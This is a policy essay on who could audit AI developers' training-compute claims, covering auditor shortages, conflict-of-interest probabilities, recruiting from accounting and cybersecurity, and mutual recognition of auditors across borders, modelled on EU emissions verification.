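Illinois has already created demand for a kind of auditor that barely exists. In an accounting magazine column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) complained that the state's law describes "a profession that does not exist". More ambitious proposals will need even more people. One in Massachusetts would give IVOs early access to models and the power to question developers. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, Irwin (2026) found that there are too few skilled people to staff such a system, and that training them may take longer than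 many supporters realise.

Compute auditing may be easier to staff than safety evaluation because its methods need less updating. Krywko warned in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. New training techniques can also complicate a FLOP count, but auditors will still multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time, and electricity invoices have changed little in ten years.

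Brundage and colleagues propose combining accountants and cybersecurity auditors, who are used to tracing records, with AI specialists under a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit. They also suggest training academic researchers, many of whom have the technical skills and could benefit from the extra income.

The newcomers would also have conflicts of interest. If each had the same one-in-two chance of a conflict as the original four bodies, adding three would cut the risk of leaving a developer without an auditor from 32 to 5 percent. But large professional firms install AI systems for their clients and often work with the developers. If that raised each newcomer's chance of a conflict to three in four, the risk would fall only to 15 percent. This would still be a clear improvement, and would cost less than building three specialised bodies from nothing.

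Firms from other fields also have a commercial interest in how regulators define the job. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article about the White House's AI deal, Desai (2026) argued that the deal has a large loophole and asked who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance. The question is good, but a firm that already holds an accreditation will prefer rules that require it.

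Skill in tracing records also has limits. Brundage and colleagues consider it technically hard to account for all of a developer's computing power, and expect auditors to take the developer's compute claims on trust in less thorough audits. The most demanding audits they describe, which are designed to detect deliberate deception, are not yet feasible. An accounting firm could probably catch a run that a developer left out by mistake, but might miss one disguised as customer traffic. A regulator that hires auditors from other fields should start with the audits that need the least specialist judgement, such as those of developers whose figures are far from a threshold.

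### Recognising auditors across borders

Countries could also share their auditors. Suppose two countries each have six developers and four audit bodies, and each body has a one in two chance of a conflict with any given developer. If developers must use a body from their own country, there is a 54 percent chance that at least one of the 12 developers has no eligible auditor. If all eight bodies can work in both countries, the chance falls to 5 percent. The ratio of auditors to developers is the same in both cases, but eight bodies are much less likely than four to have all advised the same developer.

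For emissions, Article 67 of the EU's AVR already obliges each member state to accept verifiers accredited by another state's accreditation body, provided that body has passed a peer evaluation. In a peer evaluation, assessors check whether the body accredits verifiers properly, and they publish the outcome. Foreign verifiers must meet the same requirements as local ones, according to the European Commission's quick guide. If it makes no economic sense for a country to have its own accreditation body, it must use another country's.

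Supervision also covers verifiers' work abroad. The home accreditation body can ask its counterpart in the host country to watch a verifier at work there. If the host country's regulator finds that a foreign verifier has broken the rules, it informs the home body, which must treat the report as a complaint and reply within three months. When the home body suspends a verifier, it must tell the authorities in every country where the verifier is working.

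This arrangement works because every member state applies the same regulation, and compute has no equivalent. Two regulators could recognise each other's auditors despite different thresholds, but they would first have to agree on what counts as training compute. Otherwise, an auditor trained to leave out practice text in one country would produce figures that are too low in another. The running cost would be modest, mainly a few assessors' time and travel for the peer evaluations, but negotiating a common counting rule could take years.

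The accreditation bodies would have interests of their own. A country that wants its audit firms to win work abroad may accredit them too easily, and a developer could then choose a firm accredited in the most lenient country. Peer evaluation reduces this risk, though evaluators have a reason to be lenient because their own organisations will also be evaluated.

Secrecy is the greater obstacle. A French developer might not want an American body to see its training records, especially if the US government could demand them. Brundage and colleagues note that Chinese law restricts the export of important data, while American export controls and investment reviews can block access in the other direction. Rival countries are therefore unlikely to recognize much of each other's auditing.

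Recognition also adds no auditors if the same few bodies already work everywhere. Evaluation organisations set up the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards, and its founding members are all in the United States and the United Kingdom. An EU regulator could fill a gap quickly by recognising their auditors. An American regulator would benefit later, once other countries had trained their own auditors. American states could start sooner by recognising each other's auditors, because California, New York and Illinois already use the same threshold.
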